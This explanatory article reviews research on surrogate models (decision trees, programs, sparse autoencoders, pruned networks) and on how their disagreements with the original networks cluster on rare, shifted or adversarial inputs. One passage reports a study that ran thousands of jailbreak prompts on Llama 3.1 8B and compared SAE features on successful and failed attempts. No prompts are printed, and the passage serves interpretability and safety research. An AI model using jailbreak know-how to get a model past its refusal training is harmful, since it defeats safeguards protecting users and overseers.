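# Why Disagreement Between Neural Networks and Their Extracted Surrogates Clusters on Rare and Off-Distribution Inputs

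## What is a surrogate, and what does its fidelity score measure?

A surrogate is a simpler model or program that people build from a trained neural network, or fit to its outputs, and then study in the network's place. The network computes each answer by arithmetic on numbers set during training, often millions or billions of them, and nobody can read its behaviour off those numbers. A decision tree, a short program or a stripped-down copy may give nearly the same answers in a form that a person can follow or software can check. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) connects today's methods to work in the early 1990s that turned recurrent networks, which process a sequence one symbol at a time, into finite-state machines.

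People who rely on a surrogate usually report its fidelity as a single figure, the share of ordinary test inputs on which it agrees with the network. A figure of 98% doesn't show where the other 2% lies. The disagreements could be spread evenly or fall mostly on inputs that are rare, unfamiliar or chosen by an attacker. How much their distribution matters depends on what the surrogate is for.

### What people use surrogates for

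Many people build surrogates to understand what the network does. In a language model, components called attention heads set how much each word draws on the others. In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) had a second language model write Python programs that reproduce a head's attention pattern from the text alone, so that a reader can inspect code instead of matrices. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2024) describes the hope behind such work: someone who understands the simplified model should be able to predict what the original will do in unfamiliar situations. Those situations include inputs on which nobody has measured how closely the two models match.

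Others want a surrogate they can prove things about. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions and ends at an answer, so software can check it. In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) trained trees to imitate game-playing networks and proved that one tree never loses a toy game based on Pong. Because the proof is about the tree, fidelity stops mattering once the tree plays in the network's place. If the network keeps playing, the guarantee applies to it only as far as the two agree.

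In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, Farooq and Iqbal (2026) derived decision trees from the networks that steer groups of five to seven drones. Using verification software on the trees, they calculated a collision probability of 0.3%, below the limit of 1%. They then simulated the original networks, and the results were within 0.6 percentage points of the verified figures across the safety properties. This is a reasonable check, although a 0.6-point difference is twice the collision probability itself.

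A third use is to estimate how likely the network is to behave in a specified way. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) study outputs that random sampling would almost never produce. One of their methods fits a simple probability distribution to the network's raw output scores and uses it to estimate the rare output's probability. This distribution serves as a surrogate in the region with the least data to fit.

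### Three ways of making one

The first way is to fit a new model to the network's outputs. The maker feeds inputs to the network, records its answers and trains something simpler on the pairs:

- Farooq and Iqbal fitted each decision tree to 100,000 recorded pairs of situation and action.
- Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, fitted a linear model, a weighted sum of the inputs, to a network that predicts medical insurance costs.
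- Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, extracted a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states that accepts or rejects strings.
- Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, trained a "student" network on the output probabilities of a "teacher".

The second way to make a surrogate is to cut away most of the network and keep what remains. A circuit is a subset of components claimed to be enough for a particular task. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) kept three connections in a transformer of about 8,000 parameters and set the contributions of the rest to zero. The resulting circuit picks the right closing quotation mark on all 128 inputs of the task. Low-rank projection is less drastic. Friedman and colleagues let an attention head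 use only the few directions along which its internal vectors vary most. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) rewrote small transformers as programs and then pruned every part whose removal hardly changed the output.

The third way keeps the network running but replaces some of its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes, with a reconstruction. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that represents those activations as a few active features and rebuilds them from the features with some error. The surrogate is then the original network running on the rebuilt activations. Friedman and colleagues used a cruder method of this kind, sorting an attention head's internal vectors into clusters and replacing each vector with the centre of its cluster.

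### Average fidelity and the disagreement set

Suppose that a network f labels photographs of road signs, and that a decision tree g is its surrogate. Let D, the reference distribution, be the photographs that car cameras take in one country over a year. The average fidelity of g is the probability that the two give the same label on a photograph drawn from D:

Fidelity(D) = Pr[ f(x) = g(x) ], with x drawn from D.

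In practice, people estimate fidelity by counting matches in a sample. Farooq and Iqbal report 97.9% on 20,000 held-out pairs, or about 420 mismatches.

The disagreement set is the set of all inputs x for which f(x) ≠ g(x), including inputs that D never produces. Fidelity is one minus the probability of this set under D. The set depends only on f and g, but its probability also depends on D, so changing D can raise or lower the fidelity score even when both models stay the same.

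A fidelity score also depends on what counts as "the same output". Huang and colleagues count a match only if the program and the network make the same prediction at every scored position in a sequence, and they call a program faithful if it scores 90% or above. The definition of a match can change the score a lot. *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* (Lee, Oozeer and Quirke, 2026) shows this for correctness rather than fidelity. On an addition task, the paper's model got 75% of output symbols right but under 3% of complete answers.

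When the output is a number, exact equality is too much to ask, and the usual score is R-squared:

R² = 1 − (mean of (f(x) − g(x))²) / (variance of f(x)), both taken over D.

A surrogate that matches the network perfectly scores 1, and one that does no better than always predicting the network's average output scores 0. Because the variance of the network's output is in the denominator, two groups of inputs can have different scores even when the surrogate's error is the same in both. If the mean squared error is 1 in each group, but the network's output has variance 10 in one and 2 in the other, R² is 0.9 in the first and 0.5 in the second.

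When the output is a set of probabilities, people often use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For one input, it is the sum over labels j of p(j) × log(p(j)/q(j)), where p holds the network's probabilities and q the surrogate's. The score is the average over D, and 0 means identical probabilities. KL divergence and label agreement can rank two surrogates in opposite orders. Suppose the network gives "stop" 51% and "yield" 49%. A surrogate that gives 99% and 1% has the same top label but a divergence of about 1.6. Another that gives 49% and 51% has a divergence below 0.001, even though its top label is wrong.

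Each of these scores is defined over a distribution D, so a fidelity figure reported without D is incomplete. Somani makes the same point about proofs, where the domain is part of the claim. One of his circuits, built inside a GPT-2-sized model, agrees with a reference program on all 1,280 listed prompts, but a solver found a counterexample outside the list. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) uses "surrogate" differently, for an open language model that stands in for a closed one, but its results also show how much the choice of inputs matters. On a set of yes-or-no questions, the squared correlation between two models' confidence was 0.66. When the questions were split by correct answer, it was only 0.42 for one group and 0.35 for the other. Much of the pooled correlation came from both models distinguishing the "yes" questions from the "no" questions.

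The input distribution can also affect how the surrogate is built. Friedman and colleagues computed their projections and clusters from 1,000 training sequences, so a different sample would have given a different surrogate.

### Fidelity, accuracy and functional equivalence

A surrogate's fidelity is its agreement with the network, including the network's mistakes, while its accuracy is its agreement with the truth. If the network reads faded "80" signs as "60", a surrogate that reads them correctly loses fidelity. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) draws this distinction for attackers who copy a model that they can only query. An attacker who wants a working product needs an accurate copy, but one who wants to practice attacks on the original needs a faithful copy, because it has to fail where the original fails. Anyone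 who studies a surrogate for safety needs fidelity for the same reason.

The two scores can differ in practice. Eshbaugh's linear surrogate for insurance costs had an R² of 0.92 against the network but only 0.67 against the true costs. The network itself scored 0.87 on the true costs, and a linear model trained directly on them scored 0.78. So the surrogate matched the network closely but did not capture what made the network more accurate than a plain linear model.

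High agreement does not show that one model copied the other. Stanton and colleagues point out that two independently trained models with accuracies of 75% and 95% must agree on at least 70% of inputs, because both must be right on at least that many. It is also a mistake to infer agreement from equal performance, because two models can have the same perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, and make their errors on different sentences. Hayes and colleagues replaced a quarter of the attention heads in their models with programs and report an average rise in perplexity as low as 16%, which measures accuracy rather than agreement with the original models.

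Functional equivalence, the strictest of the three notions, requires f(x) = g(x) for every possible input. Jagielski and colleagues note that it implies a fidelity of 1 on every distribution, so the choice of D does not matter. They also prove that deciding whether two networks are equivalent is NP-hard even when all the weights are known, so no known method does it efficiently in general. Weiss and colleagues therefore used an approximate test to compare the automaton with the network.

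A surrogate can sometimes be exactly equivalent to its network. Huang and colleagues prove that a transformer whose normalisation steps are linear has an exactly equivalent program, but the program grows exponentially with the size of the transformer. Readable programs appear only after pruning, which can introduce disagreement with the transformer.

### Tail, shifted and adversarial inputs

"Unusual input" can mean three different things. The first is a tail input, which belongs to D but appears rarely. In the road sign example, a stop sign half covered in snow might appear once in 2,000 photographs. A claim about fidelity in the tail is a claim about D, so more data from D can settle it. But a random test set of 10,000 photographs would contain only about five such signs, so the tester has to collect more of them.

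Distribution shift is a change in the inputs or in how often each kind occurs. A car maker might take the classifier to a colder country, where snow-covered signs are common. If they look like the snow-covered signs at home, the disagreement rate measured on those still applies, and only its weight in the average changes. But if the new country's signs have shapes and lettering that D never contained, fidelity on them has to be measured with data from that country, because no amount of data from D can substitute for it.

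An adversarial input is one that somebody has searched for or altered on purpose, such as a stop sign with stickers placed so that the network classifies it as a speed limit sign. Claims about fidelity on adversarial inputs concern the worst case that a search can reach. A random sample is nearly useless as evidence for them, because such inputs may have almost no probability under any natural distribution. Finding one disagreement refutes a claim that none exists, but failing to find one doesn't prove the claim, which requires a proof or an exhaustive check. An attacker may search for an error by the network, which the surrogate may or may not share, or search directly for an input on which the two differ.

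### The concentration ratio

The concentration ratio measures how much disagreements cluster on a group of inputs. It is the disagreement rate within the group divided by the overall disagreement rate, and it equals 1 when disagreements are spread evenly. For example, if a network and its surrogate disagree on 2,000 of 100,000 road-sign photographs, the overall rate is 2%. If 1,000 of the photographs show snow-covered signs and the two disagree on 200 of those, the rate within that group is 20% and the ratio is 10.

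Even so, 1,800 of the 2,000 disagreements are on photographs without snow. A high ratio means that disagreement is more likely than average on an input in the group, but most disagreements can still fall outside it. The ratio can also rise while the surrogate improves. If a better tree cuts the rate in snow to 10% and the overall rate to 0.5%, the ratio doubles to 20, so it should always be reported with the raw rates. For adversarial inputs, the numerator is the success rate of a particular search, so a stronger search gives a larger ratio for the same pair of models.

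Real ratios can be far larger than 10. Lee and colleagues took a model trained to count repeated symbols and ran it on all 335,922 possible inputs of up to seven symbols. It gave 42 wrong answers, all among the 222 inputs in which some symbol appears six or seven times. The error rate is about 19% in that group and 0.0125% overall, a ratio of roughly 1,500. This ratio is for errors against the truth, not disagreements with a network. Lee and colleagues described the group after seeing the failures, which tends to inflate a ratio because some description will fit almost any short list of errors. But there is an independent reason to single out this group, since such high counts were rare or absent in the training data.

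## Do surrogates match their networks less well when the input distribution shifts?

Surrogates often match their networks less well when the input distribution shifts, but some shifts don't affect the match. When a surrogate diverges from its network, it can be either worse or better at the task. Friedman and colleagues tested this directly on small transformers, using tasks simple enough that they could decide exactly what would be new in each test set.

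### Balanced brackets

Their main task used a Dyck language, in which every opening bracket needs a closing bracket of the same type and pairs can nest. For example, "([])[]" belongs to the language but "([)]" does not. Their version has 20 types of bracket and a maximum nesting depth of 10. The transformer reads a sentence from left to right and predicts the next bracket. To close a bracket correctly, it must find the most recent one that is still open, which may be far back. The researchers measured accuracy only on closing brackets at least 10 positions after their partners.

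They trained the network on 200,000 sentences. The test sets, of 20,000 sentences each, differ in structure, meaning the order of opening and closing brackets regardless of type, and in depth:

- **Seen structures:** the structure occurs in the training set, but with other bracket types.
- **Unseen structures:** no training sentence has this structure, though the depth stays within the training limit.
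- **Unseen depths:** the sentences come from a version of the language that allows a depth of 20, and they reach or pass the old limit of 10.

The network has two layers with one attention head each. Its accuracy was perfect on seen structures, nearly perfect on unseen structures and about 75% on unseen depths. The first layer seems to compute the depth at each position, and the second layer uses the depth to find the open bracket. An attention head searches by comparing a "query" vector at the current position with a "key" vector at each earlier position and giving the most weight to the best match.

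Friedman and colleagues built a surrogate by projecting the second layer's 32-dimensional keys and queries onto the directions in which they vary most across a sample of training sentences. With four dimensions, the surrogate made the same prediction as the network almost 100% of the time on structures seen in training. On unseen structures the two disagreed considerably more often, although the network was still almost always right. Fidelity also fell on unseen depths, and clustering the vectors instead of projecting them gave the same pattern. Anyone who judged the network by the four-dimensional surrogate would have underestimated how well it generalises.

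Here, sentences with unseen structures still fall within the training distribution. Thirty brackets can balance in about 9.7 million ways even before their types are chosen, so a fresh sample from that distribution consists almost entirely of structures missing from the training set. Friedman and colleagues tested such a sample, and the results were nearly identical to those for unseen structures longer than 32 brackets. The near-100% figure therefore comes from an unusually easy test set, in which no sentence has more than 30 brackets. If D is the training distribution, the four-dimensional surrogate's average fidelity on D was well short of 100%, and an ordinary random test set would have shown this. Only nesting beyond depth 10 is a true shift, because D never produces it.

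Length probably explains part of the gap, but the surrogate also did worse on unseen structures of at most 32 brackets. On those structures, its attention tended to land on an earlier bracket, an even number of positions away from the one the network chose. This seems to happen because the network's vectors strongly encode whether a depth is odd or even, and the projection keeps this coarse feature but blurs the finer differences between depths. The coarse feature may be enough on easy sentences.

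Adding dimensions did not fully solve the problem for deep nesting, since a surrogate with eight dimensions did poorly at depths 11 and 12 in cases where the network succeeded. Friedman and colleagues suggest that the network uses extra directions for deeper levels, and that the projection drops them because it was computed from shallower sentences. If so, including deeper sentences in the sample should help, but it may not help enough, because a feature in the sample can still vary too little for the projection to keep it.

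### A surrogate that outperforms its network

The same paper includes a simplification that uses no data. The network spreads its attention over many earlier brackets but usually puts nearly all of it on one. Friedman and colleagues replaced this with "one-hot" attention, which puts all the weight on the highest-scoring bracket. This surrogate stayed faithful to the network on seen and unseen structures, including the long ones where the projection failed.

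The surrogate with one-hot attention stopped being faithful to the network on unseen nesting depths, where it was slightly more accurate than the network. In deep sentences, the network often gives the correct bracket the most attention but leaves enough on other brackets to spoil the prediction. One-hot attention prevents this error by putting all the attention on the top-scoring bracket. Someone who studied the surrogate would therefore expect the network to handle some deep sentences that it gets wrong.

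So the same network has one surrogate that generalises worse than it does and another that generalises better. The one that generalises better is more dangerous for someone deciding whether a system is reliable enough to deploy, because it can make the network look more reliable than it is. When checking whether a system has a harmful ability, the other surrogate is the bigger concern, because it may fail at something the network can do.

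### Code in unfamiliar languages

The bracket task is artificial, so Friedman and colleagues also trained larger transformers, with four layers and four attention heads per layer, to predict the next character of computer code. They trained on about 200,000 Java functions with brackets nested at most three deep, then tested on new Java functions, more deeply nested Java, and JavaScript, PHP and Go. They projected the keys and queries of one head at a time. In the main comparison, they counted only characters that the original network predicted correctly.

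Averaged over heads, agreement was consistently lower on the unfamiliar languages than on Java, and the difference was statistically significant at every level of simplification. The difference was small when the network was predicting spaces or Java's reserved words, which can often be guessed from the characters just before them. It was larger for closing brackets and for names that had appeared earlier in the function, where the network has to use information from a particular earlier position.

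The largest drop came from one head on characters in repeated names. When the surrogate kept 16 of that head's 64 dimensions, it agreed with the network on 75% of these characters in Java and on as few as 61% in an unfamiliar language. The disagreement rate rose from 25% to 39%, a factor of about 1.6. This head seems to be part of an "induction head", which finds an earlier occurrence of the current text and copies what came next. These figures are for the worst head on one kind of character, so they are weak evidence of the typical effect. The surrogate already matched the network poorly on these characters in ordinary Java.

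Deeper nesting produced no visible gap overall in Java, although it had caused problems in the bracket language. The researchers' explanation is that programmers don't choose brackets at random, so the surrounding code often shows which type must come next, and a damaged attention head matters less. Consistent with this, deeper nesting did reduce agreement on closing brackets alone. The gap also grew somewhat when the researchers reassigned the bracket types at random and added more types, which makes the surrounding code less informative.

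The surrogate agreed with the network less often in every setting when the network's prediction of a closing bracket was wrong, although the gap in agreement between familiar and unfamiliar code was generally smaller than for correct predictions. Measuring agreement only on correct predictions therefore misses some of the disagreement.

### What makes a shift harmful

A surrogate can match its network as well on unfamiliar inputs as on familiar ones. Friedman and colleagues also trained models on SCAN, a task that turns instructions such as "turn thrice" into sequences of commands. One test used the verb "jump" in new combinations, after training data that contained it only as an isolated word. The network was about 99% accurate, and simplifying its attention heads caused no visible drop in fidelity compared with familiar instructions. Earlier research had found that networks that pass this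 test represent "jump" much like other verbs, so a simplification computed from those verbs would fit "jump" too. In another test, with sequences longer than any in training, the same simplifications produced a small but consistent gap in fidelity.

Two shifts along the same variable can also affect a surrogate's fidelity differently. In *Fidelity Isn't Accuracy* (since revised as *Faithful to What?*), Eshbaugh (2025) fitted a linear surrogate to a network that predicts California house values from census data such as income, house age and location. The surrogate's R² against the network was about 0.70, so it missed about 30% of the variance in the network's output. That error could differ between rich and poor areas, so a shift toward richer areas could affect fidelity differently from a shift toward poorer ones.

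Suppose a network's predictions rise steadily with income in richer areas but level off in the poorest ones. A linear surrogate could then match the network well on a test set of rich areas and badly on a set of poor ones, even if both sets were equally far from the average. Such a surrogate can match a network on extreme inputs if the network's output keeps the same slope, and it can fail much closer to the average if the slope changes.

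For inputs that D can produce, there is an exact rule for when a shift raises disagreement. Let D′ be the new distribution, and let w(x) be the number of times more common an input x is under D′ than under D. Let d(x) be 1 if the network and the surrogate disagree on x, and 0 if they agree. The disagreement rate under D′ is the average of w(x) × d(x) over D. Since w averages 1 over D, this gives:

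Disagreement(D′) = Disagreement(D) + Cov(w, d), with the covariance taken over D.

A shift lowers fidelity if, on balance, it makes inputs on which the network and its surrogate disagree more common. In the road-sign example, the disagreement rate was 20% in snow and about 1.8% elsewhere. If 30% of the photographs in a colder country show snow, and the rates within each group stay the same, overall disagreement rises from 2% to 7.3%. In a country without snow, it falls to 1.8%, so the shift improves fidelity.

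The rule can't predict fidelity on inputs that D never produces, such as brackets nested 11 deep or, in many applications, uniformly random inputs, because w has no finite value there. Fidelity on these inputs depends on how each model extrapolates, so predicting it requires knowing what the network computes on them and whether the simplification removed any of that computation. The bracket network relied on fine differences in depth that the four-dimensional surrogate had lost. The copying head seems to depend more on its extra dimensions in unfamiliar languages than in Java.

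But these explanations came after the results, and predicting the harm in advance is harder. Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that they had no precise prediction of where the network would represent deeper levels, because they had not worked out what its lower layers do. This is a problem for anyone who wants to use a surrogate in unfamiliar situations, because deciding whether to trust it there requires some of the understanding of the network that the surrogate was supposed to provide.

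### Sparse autoencoders on unfamiliar text

For large language models, the evidence is less direct. The most varied tests on unfamiliar text have measured how well an SAE rebuilds a model's activations, but haven't checked what happens to the model's output.

Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, trained a 25-million-parameter model only on simple, cleanly spelled children's stories, then trained SAEs on its activations for the same stories. They then introduced typos by swapping neighbouring letters, substituting nearby keys or changing capitals, with one typo per affected word. As the share of affected words rose, the SAE used steadily more features to describe the text, reaching nearly 30% more than for the clean version when every word had a typo.

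They combined this effect with reconstruction error in an "energy score":

Energy = (squared reconstruction error / median error on the training data) + Σ zᵢ × log((1 − pᵢ) / pᵢ).

Here zᵢ is the strength of feature i on the input, and pᵢ is the share of training examples on which that feature is active. A feature active on half the examples contributes nothing, while one active on 1% of them has a weight of about 4.6. The score therefore rises when the SAE rebuilds the activations badly, when it uses features that are normally rare, or both. It was higher for every kind of unfamiliar text that they tried on the small model:

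| Text | Mean energy score | Change from clean stories |
|---|---|---|
| Clean stories | 527.9 | – |
| Modern poetry | 558.0 | +5.7% |
| Stories with typos in half the words | 568.7 | +7.7% |
| Shakespeare | 600.4 | +13.7% |

The pattern also held in Llama 3.1 8B, a much larger model whose training data probably included many typos. Its mean score rose from 771.8 on clean stories to 858.9 when 80% of the words had typos.

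The higher energy score evidently reflects that these texts are unusual, so a monitor could use it as a warning. But it does not by itself mean that the SAE is a worse surrogate. Suresh and colleagues chose SAEs that can use as many features as an input needs, so some of the increase may come from extra features that help describe strange activations. Only the reconstruction error counts directly against the SAE, and the combined score does not separate the two. Many other SAEs have a fixed number of active features, so unfamiliar text would probably increase their reconstruction error instead.

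The jailbreak results are even further from a fidelity test. A jailbreak is a prompt written to get a model to comply with a request it was trained to refuse. Suresh and colleagues ran 9,938 of them on Llama 3.1 8B, and 4,571 succeeded. Of the 100 SAE features most strongly correlated with success, an average of 10.2 were active on successful jailbreaks and 5.3 on failed ones. Selecting the features this way guarantees some difference, although successful jailbreaks also activated more features in total. Both groups are adversarial prompts, so the comparison cannot show whether the SAE describes jailbreaks less accurately than ordinary requests.

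Typos also made the models themselves less accurate. With typos in 5% of the words, Llama's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, fell from 66.7% to 51.0%. This drop is not evidence about surrogates, because the fidelity of the model running on rebuilt activations would not have changed if it gave the same wrong answers.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) tested classifiers built from SAE features on eight shifted datasets, some of which changed the language of the text or replaced historical figures with cartoon characters. These classifiers often generalised worse than ordinary logistic regression. The features may be missing something that matters on the new data, or they may be a poor basis for that kind of classifier. The result therefore supports the concern about shift but doesn't measure fidelity.

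### From reconstruction error to changed outputs

Reconstruction error does not always cause output disagreement, because later layers can dampen some errors and amplify others. Let e be the difference between the rebuilt activations and the originals. When e is small, the gap between the model's top two output scores changes by roughly the dot product of e with the gradient of that gap. If the gap is 0.5 and the gradient has length 3, an error of length 0.2 pointing directly against the gradient lowers the gap by about 0.6, which changes the model's answer. By the same approximation, an error five times as long but at right angles to the gradient leaves the gap almost unchanged.

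Unfamiliar text could therefore raise the reconstruction error without changing many outputs. It could also change outputs without raising the error. If a strange prompt gives the model's two most likely words nearly equal probabilities, an error no larger than usual may be enough to change which one it outputs.

The standard way to measure the effect on outputs is to run the model with the rebuilt activations and record the rise in cross-entropy, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the actual next word or word fragment. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that standard SAEs worsen predictions even before any shift, on ordinary validation text. Across nine language models, the rise in cross-entropy ranges from 0.080 for Gemma-2-9B to 0.238 for Pythia-6.9B, equivalent to a rise in perplexity of about 8% and 27%.

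The same experiment shows that the degradation depends on what the SAE gets wrong. Restoring the activations' first principal component, the single direction in which they vary most, reduced the degradation by 44% in Qwen-2.5-7B but by only 0.6% in Pythia-70M. The training objective also matters. People usually train SAEs only to minimise reconstruction error. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (Karvonen, 2025) added a short final stage that also penalises changes in the model's output probabilities. This stage used a few percent of a typical training budget and reduced the rise in cross-entropy by 20–50%. A little extra training can therefore remove some of the output error that reconstruction training leaves, at least on familiar text.

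Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *FaithfulSAE*, measured both reconstruction error and the rise in cross-entropy as the text changed. For each of five language models, from GPT-2 Small to Llama 3.1 8B, they trained SAEs on three large collections: The Pile and FineWeb, which are mostly web text, and text that the model had generated itself with no prompt. They then tested every SAE on all three collections, as well as on OpenWebText and a set of simple stories.

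SAEs trained on FineWeb caused a markedly larger rise in cross-entropy and did worse overall across the five collections, while those trained on the model's own text were more stable from one collection to another. SAEs trained on The Pile did about as well as those trained on the model's own text, so self-generated text has no clear advantage over a sufficiently varied collection. An SAE's good score on one body of text may therefore not carry over to another, and how well it carries over can depend on the SAE's training data.

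Cross-entropy, like perplexity, measures how well each model predicts the text, so it does not measure disagreement directly. Two models with the same average can still prefer different words. The five collections also leave out the inputs that Suresh and colleagues studied, so Cho and colleagues' results do not show how often rebuilding the activations would change a model's answer to a misspelled question or a jailbreak.

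## Do disagreements gather on rare cases within the ordinary distribution?

Most of the evidence comes from compression, which engineers use to make networks smaller and faster. Two common methods are pruning, which sets many of a network's weights to zero, and quantization, which stores the weights with less precision. A compressed network often has almost the same average score as the original, so comparing the two can show where a simplification's remaining errors fall, even though the compressed network is no easier to interpret.

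### Images that change label after pruning

The finding that compression affects some inputs far more than others goes back to Hooker, Courville and colleagues' 2019 paper, *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* They trained networks to classify photographs from ImageNet, which has 1,000 object classes, and from two other datasets. At each level of pruning, they trained 30 networks from different random starting points, removing the smallest weights during training. They also trained 30 unpruned networks. A test image counted as a "pruning-identified exemplar" if the pruned networks' most common label for it differed from the unpruned networks' most common label.

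Taking the most common of 30 labels removes much of the randomness of a single training run. But no pruned network here is a copy of a particular unpruned one, so the method compares two groups of networks rather than one network and its surrogate.

Removing 90% of the weights lowered average accuracy on ImageNet by about 4 points, from 76.68% to 72.60%, but changed the most common predicted label on 5,136 of the 50,000 test images, or about 10%. Accuracy changed less because some of the new labels corrected errors and others replaced one wrong label with another. In 637 of the 1,000 classes, the change in accuracy differed significantly from the overall change, and the average loss was far larger than the average gain.

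Pruning may not be responsible for all the changed labels. Storing the weights in 16 bits instead of 32 lowered accuracy by only 0.03 points but changed the most common label on 2,019 images, more than the 1,819 that changed when Hooker and colleagues pruned 30% of the weights. Such a small loss of precision should rarely alter a confident prediction, so many of these images were probably near-ties between labels, and even retraining the same networks might change the most common label on them.

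The unpruned networks correctly classified only 39.81% of a sample of the images that changed at 90% pruning, compared with 76.75% of all test images. Misclassified images therefore make up about 60% of the changed images but only 23% of the test set, which is a concentration ratio of roughly 2.6. For images that changed at 30% pruning, the unpruned networks' accuracy was 26.21%, and the ratio is about 3.2. Light pruning seems to affect mainly the hardest images, while heavier pruning also affects easier ones.

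Some of this clustering is unavoidable, because at most one of two different labels can be right. If two models are equally accurate on a task with only two labels, each must be right on exactly half of their disagreements, whatever the images look like. CelebA, one of the other datasets, comes close to this case. The networks only had to decide whether a celebrity was blond, and pruning 90% of the weights lowered accuracy by less than one point. The unpruned networks' score of 50.41% on the changed images is therefore almost no evidence of how difficult those images are. The ImageNet result is more informative because neither label was right on roughly half of the changed images at 30% pruning, which the arithmetic does not require.

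### Rare, difficult or mislabelled?

These studies partly mix rare inputs with mislabelled ones and with difficult ones, on which the network nearly chooses another answer. A distant road sign in fog may be difficult even if such images are common, and a sharp photograph of an unusual sign may be easy. A wrong label in the test set can make a network look less accurate than it is, but it cannot cause two models to disagree.

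Hooker and colleagues asked 85 volunteers to examine 1,230 ImageNet images, half of which were exemplars. The volunteers did not know which images were exemplars.

| What the volunteers reported | Exemplars | Other images |
|---|---|---|
| Several objects in the image | 59.15% | 39.53% |
| Object close in meaning to other classes | 43.55% | 8.9% |
| Label wrong or inadequate | 20.05% | 8.90% |
| Corrupted image, such as blur or added text | 13.72% | 14.37% |
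| Abstract depiction, such as a cartoon | 5.76% | 3.43% |

The largest relative difference is for objects that are easily confused with a neighbouring class, such as a rock crab with a fiddler crab, so it reflects difficulty rather than rarity. If an image shows both a canoe and a paddle, either label is reasonable, and a disagreement may be harmless. About a fifth of the exemplars have bad labels, so the unpruned networks' 39.81% accuracy probably understates how often their answers were sensible.

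Hooker and colleagues' ImageNet results support the claim that compression changes labels mostly on difficult or ambiguous images. They draw a broader conclusion, that compression impairs predictions on infrequent cases. But ImageNet's test set can't show an effect of class frequency, because it has the same number of images in every class. Of the properties in the table, abstract depiction is the closest to rarity, but it applies to few images in either group.

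They also tested pruned networks on ImageNet-A, a set of 7,500 natural photographs from outside the ordinary distribution, chosen because networks get them wrong. Pruning 90% of the weights reduced accuracy on these images from 0.89% to 0.36%, a relative drop of 60%. Because the pruned and unpruned networks are both wrong more than 99% of the time, we can infer little from their accuracy about how often they agree.

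ImageNet-C adds corruptions such as blur, fog and noise to ordinary test images. The same pruning lowered accuracy by 4 to 6 points on nine of the 12 corruptions in the detailed results, compared with about 4 points on clean images. It lowered accuracy by 13 to 17 points on the other three, which were all kinds of random noise. Accuracy under impulse noise, for example, fell from 42.23% to 25.29%. Pruning made the networks much more sensitive to noise but only slightly more sensitive to most other corruptions.

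### Rare diseases in medical images

Medical images allow a more direct test of rarity, because some conditions are hundreds of times as common as others. In *How Does Pruning Impact Long-Tailed Multi-Label Medical Image Classifiers?*, Holste, Jiang and colleagues (2023) trained 30 networks on each of two collections of chest X-rays, one with 112,120 images and the other with 257,018, to recognise about 20 findings. They then pruned each network by setting its smallest weights to zero, without retraining. Each pruned network is therefore a simplified version of one original network, which makes it closer to a surrogate than those in the ImageNet study.

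They measured performance with average precision, which is high when a network ranks the X-rays that show a disease above those that don't. The average over all diseases did not fall significantly until they had removed 60–65% of the weights. Beyond that point, performance generally fell earlier and further on rare diseases than on common ones. The more common a disease was in training, the more pruning it tended to take to cut its average precision by 20%, with a rank correlation of 0.61 in one collection and 0.93 in the other. Researchers call this pattern long-tail forgetting.

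For each X-ray, Holste and colleagues also averaged the outputs of the unpruned networks, did the same for the networks with 90% of their weights removed, and compared how the two averages ranked the possible findings. They took the 5% of X-rays with the lowest rank correlation as exemplars. The five rarest findings were 3 to 15 times as common among the exemplars as among other X-rays, which corresponds to concentration ratios of about 2.7 to 8.8. X-rays with four or more diseases were also 3.2 times as common among the exemplars.

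*As easy as PIE* (2025), which studies exemplars in language models, criticises the fixed 5% cut-off, which doesn't show how much disagreement there is and excludes any that falls just outside the limit. The rank correlation has another weakness, because swapping two diseases that both groups of networks rate as very unlikely counts as much as swapping the top two. The ratios therefore show which X-rays had the largest changes in ranking, but not which would have received a different diagnosis.

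Six radiologists examined 240 of the X-rays. They fully agreed with the recorded label for 55% of the exemplars and 57.5% of the others, and rated the exemplars somewhat harder to diagnose (2.5 versus 2.05 on a five-point scale). Neither difference was statistically significant, so the study provides only weak evidence about difficulty and bad labels. Its evidence about rarity is good, which makes it almost the reverse of the ImageNet study.

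Khalid, Saleem and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of Model Pruning on Long-Tail Forgetting and Explanation Reliability*, checked whether the pattern depends on the pruning method. They used four methods to remove up to 95% of the weights from two network designs, which they tested on chest X-rays and skin lesions. One method removes the smallest weights, another removes weights at random, and two, SNIP and GraSP, use gradients to decide which weights matter for training. With every method, rarer classes generally lost average precision earlier and lost a larger proportion of it, although SNIP did the least damage.

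This study measures how much performance drops in each class, not disagreement with the unpruned network. The distinction matters most for SNIP and GraSP, because Khalid and colleagues pruned those networks before training them on the medical images, which makes them separately trained models rather than simplified versions of the unpruned one.

Both medical studies measure loss in a way that may also exaggerate the effect of rarity. A network that ranks X-rays at random has an average precision roughly equal to the share of X-rays that show the condition. In Khalid and colleagues' chest X-ray test set, this floor is about 38% for the most common class, "No Finding", and 0.3% for the rarest disease. Suppose a network starts at 60% on the common class and 20% on the rare one. If pruning reduces it to ranking at random, it loses 37% of its score on the common class and 99% on the rare one.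 The floor would therefore create some of the pattern under any method, including random pruning. But it matters less for classes of intermediate frequency, and it can't explain why rare findings were so common among the exemplars, since Holste and colleagues did not use average precision to choose them.

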